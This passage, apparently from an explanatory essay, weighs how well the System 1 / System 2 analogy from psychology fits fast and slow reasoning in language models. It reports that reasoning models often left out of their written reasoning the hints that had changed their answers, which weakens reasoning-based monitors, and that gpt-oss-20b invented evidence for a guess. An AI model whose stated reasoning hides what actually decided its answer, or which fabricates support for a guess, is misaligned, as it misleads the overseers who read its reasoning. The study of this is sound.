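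Later models made the opposite mistake. In an old riddle, a boy's father dies in a car crash, and the surgeon refuses to operate because the boy is the surgeon's son. The answer is that the surgeon is his mother. The Behavioural Insights Team describes an altered version in which the surgeon announces that he or she can operate on the boy, so there is nothing to explain. In 2025, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 still answered that the surgeon was the boy's mother. People get the original wrong because they picture surgeons as men, whereas the models probably got the altered version wrong because they had seen the original so often. Both errors are quick responses to a familiar pattern, but you couldn't have predicted the models' error from a list of human biases.

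The most practical lesson from psychology may be to separate the monitor from the solver. The Behavioural Insights Team calls the monitor a "metacognitive controller" and warns that it could waste resources if it has to think hard about every request. The evidence from Nye and colleagues and SOFAI supports a separate monitor only when it has access to something the solver lacks, such as a record of the story or a set of tests. Nye and colleagues also tried a separate neural checker, which barely helped.

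Many people who use the analogy make only modest claims for it. The Behavioural Insights Team recommends behavioral science as a guide, not a blueprint, and notes that psychologists have been moving away from two distinct systems toward a spectrum. Rossi told Brodsky, "We are not trying to make AI more human." Other researchers use System 1 and System 2 only as names for processing that uses less or more computation. The disputes among psychologists don't affect that usage, because anyone can measure the computation. But the usage also gives no reason to expect more truthful answers from the mode that uses more computation. Evidence for that has to come from experiments.

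### Where it misleads

Evans and Stanovich distinguish types of thinking from modes, which are styles of Type 2 thinking that range continuously from quick and casual to slow and careful. By their definition, most thinking settings in language models don't separate two types. ChatGPT's slider from Instant to Extra High changes the amount of thinking, so it looks more like a choice of mode. A study described by the Behavioural Insights Team is consistent with this view. Researchers trained a series of models on different blends of intuitive and deliberate answers, and performance changed smoothly as the blend changed. Models trained on more deliberate answers did better at arithmetic, while those trained on more intuitive answers did better at common-sense questions.

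A hybrid model uses the same weights for its fast and slow modes, and produces each answer token by token in both. In people, brain imaging associates overriding an intuition with regions that intuitive answers don't activate in the same way. This contrast isn't decisive, because human deliberation may consist of many fast steps, each reacting to the result of the last. In practice, sharing weights means that a false date the model has learned is available to both modes.

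Written thinking resembles working memory in one respect, since it stores intermediate results for later steps. But human working memory holds very little, whereas a model can write thousands of tokens and refer back to them. Repeating "Let me think." also produced gains, which shows that not all of the text needs to contain reasoning. Dual-process theory has no obvious explanation for this.

Decoupling, which means keeping suppositions apart from beliefs, is a more serious problem. The model gpt-oss-20b failed to do this when it invented evidence for its guess about John Mylopoulos. Atmakuru and Goyal's finding that models memorize even the false statements they retract suggests the same failure. Long reasoning can therefore lack decoupling, which Evans and Stanovich consider essential to slow thinking.

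The labels also encourage designers to underrate fast answers. Practice makes human skills automatic, and De Neys thinks this is how correct intuitions arise. Training can have the same effect on models. The ChatGPT models in Hagendorff and colleagues' tests no longer needed to write out their reasoning to solve the bat-and-ball problem, and GPT-5 could state most of the Wikipedia facts in Calderon and colleagues' test without thinking. For such questions, switching to slow reasoning uses more computation and risks overturning a right answer.

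The Behavioural Insights Team gives an example of what it calls overthinking. Models predicted whether people would rate short financial statements as positive, neutral or negative, and did better when prompted to respond intuitively. The example is weaker than it looks because the people had also judged quickly. The result shows that fast answers better predict fast human answers, but not which mode would judge the companies' prospects more accurately.

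People can also use slow thinking to defend an answer they have already chosen. In an experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason, people see four cards showing A, D, 3 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They must pick the cards that could disprove the rule that an A always has a 3 on the back. The right choice is A and 7, but only about 10% of people make it. Many choose A and 3, the two symbols named in the rule, and then justify the choice with logical arguments. Evans and Stanovich know of no participant who said they chose those cards because the rule named them.

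Models' explanations are unreliable in a similar way. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints about the answer to test questions and examined cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. For a fast-then-slow system, this limits any trigger that checks the reasoning for flaws, as PRIME's Reflection Agent does, because the written reasoning may be sound even though something else determined the answer.

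People can also look things up, which the popular picture of slow thinking leaves out. Someone who can't remember when Picasso died usually looks up the year instead of concentrating until it comes to mind. Calling a model's slow path "System 2" obscures whether it can do the same, and PRIME's slow path had almost no advantage without retrieval.
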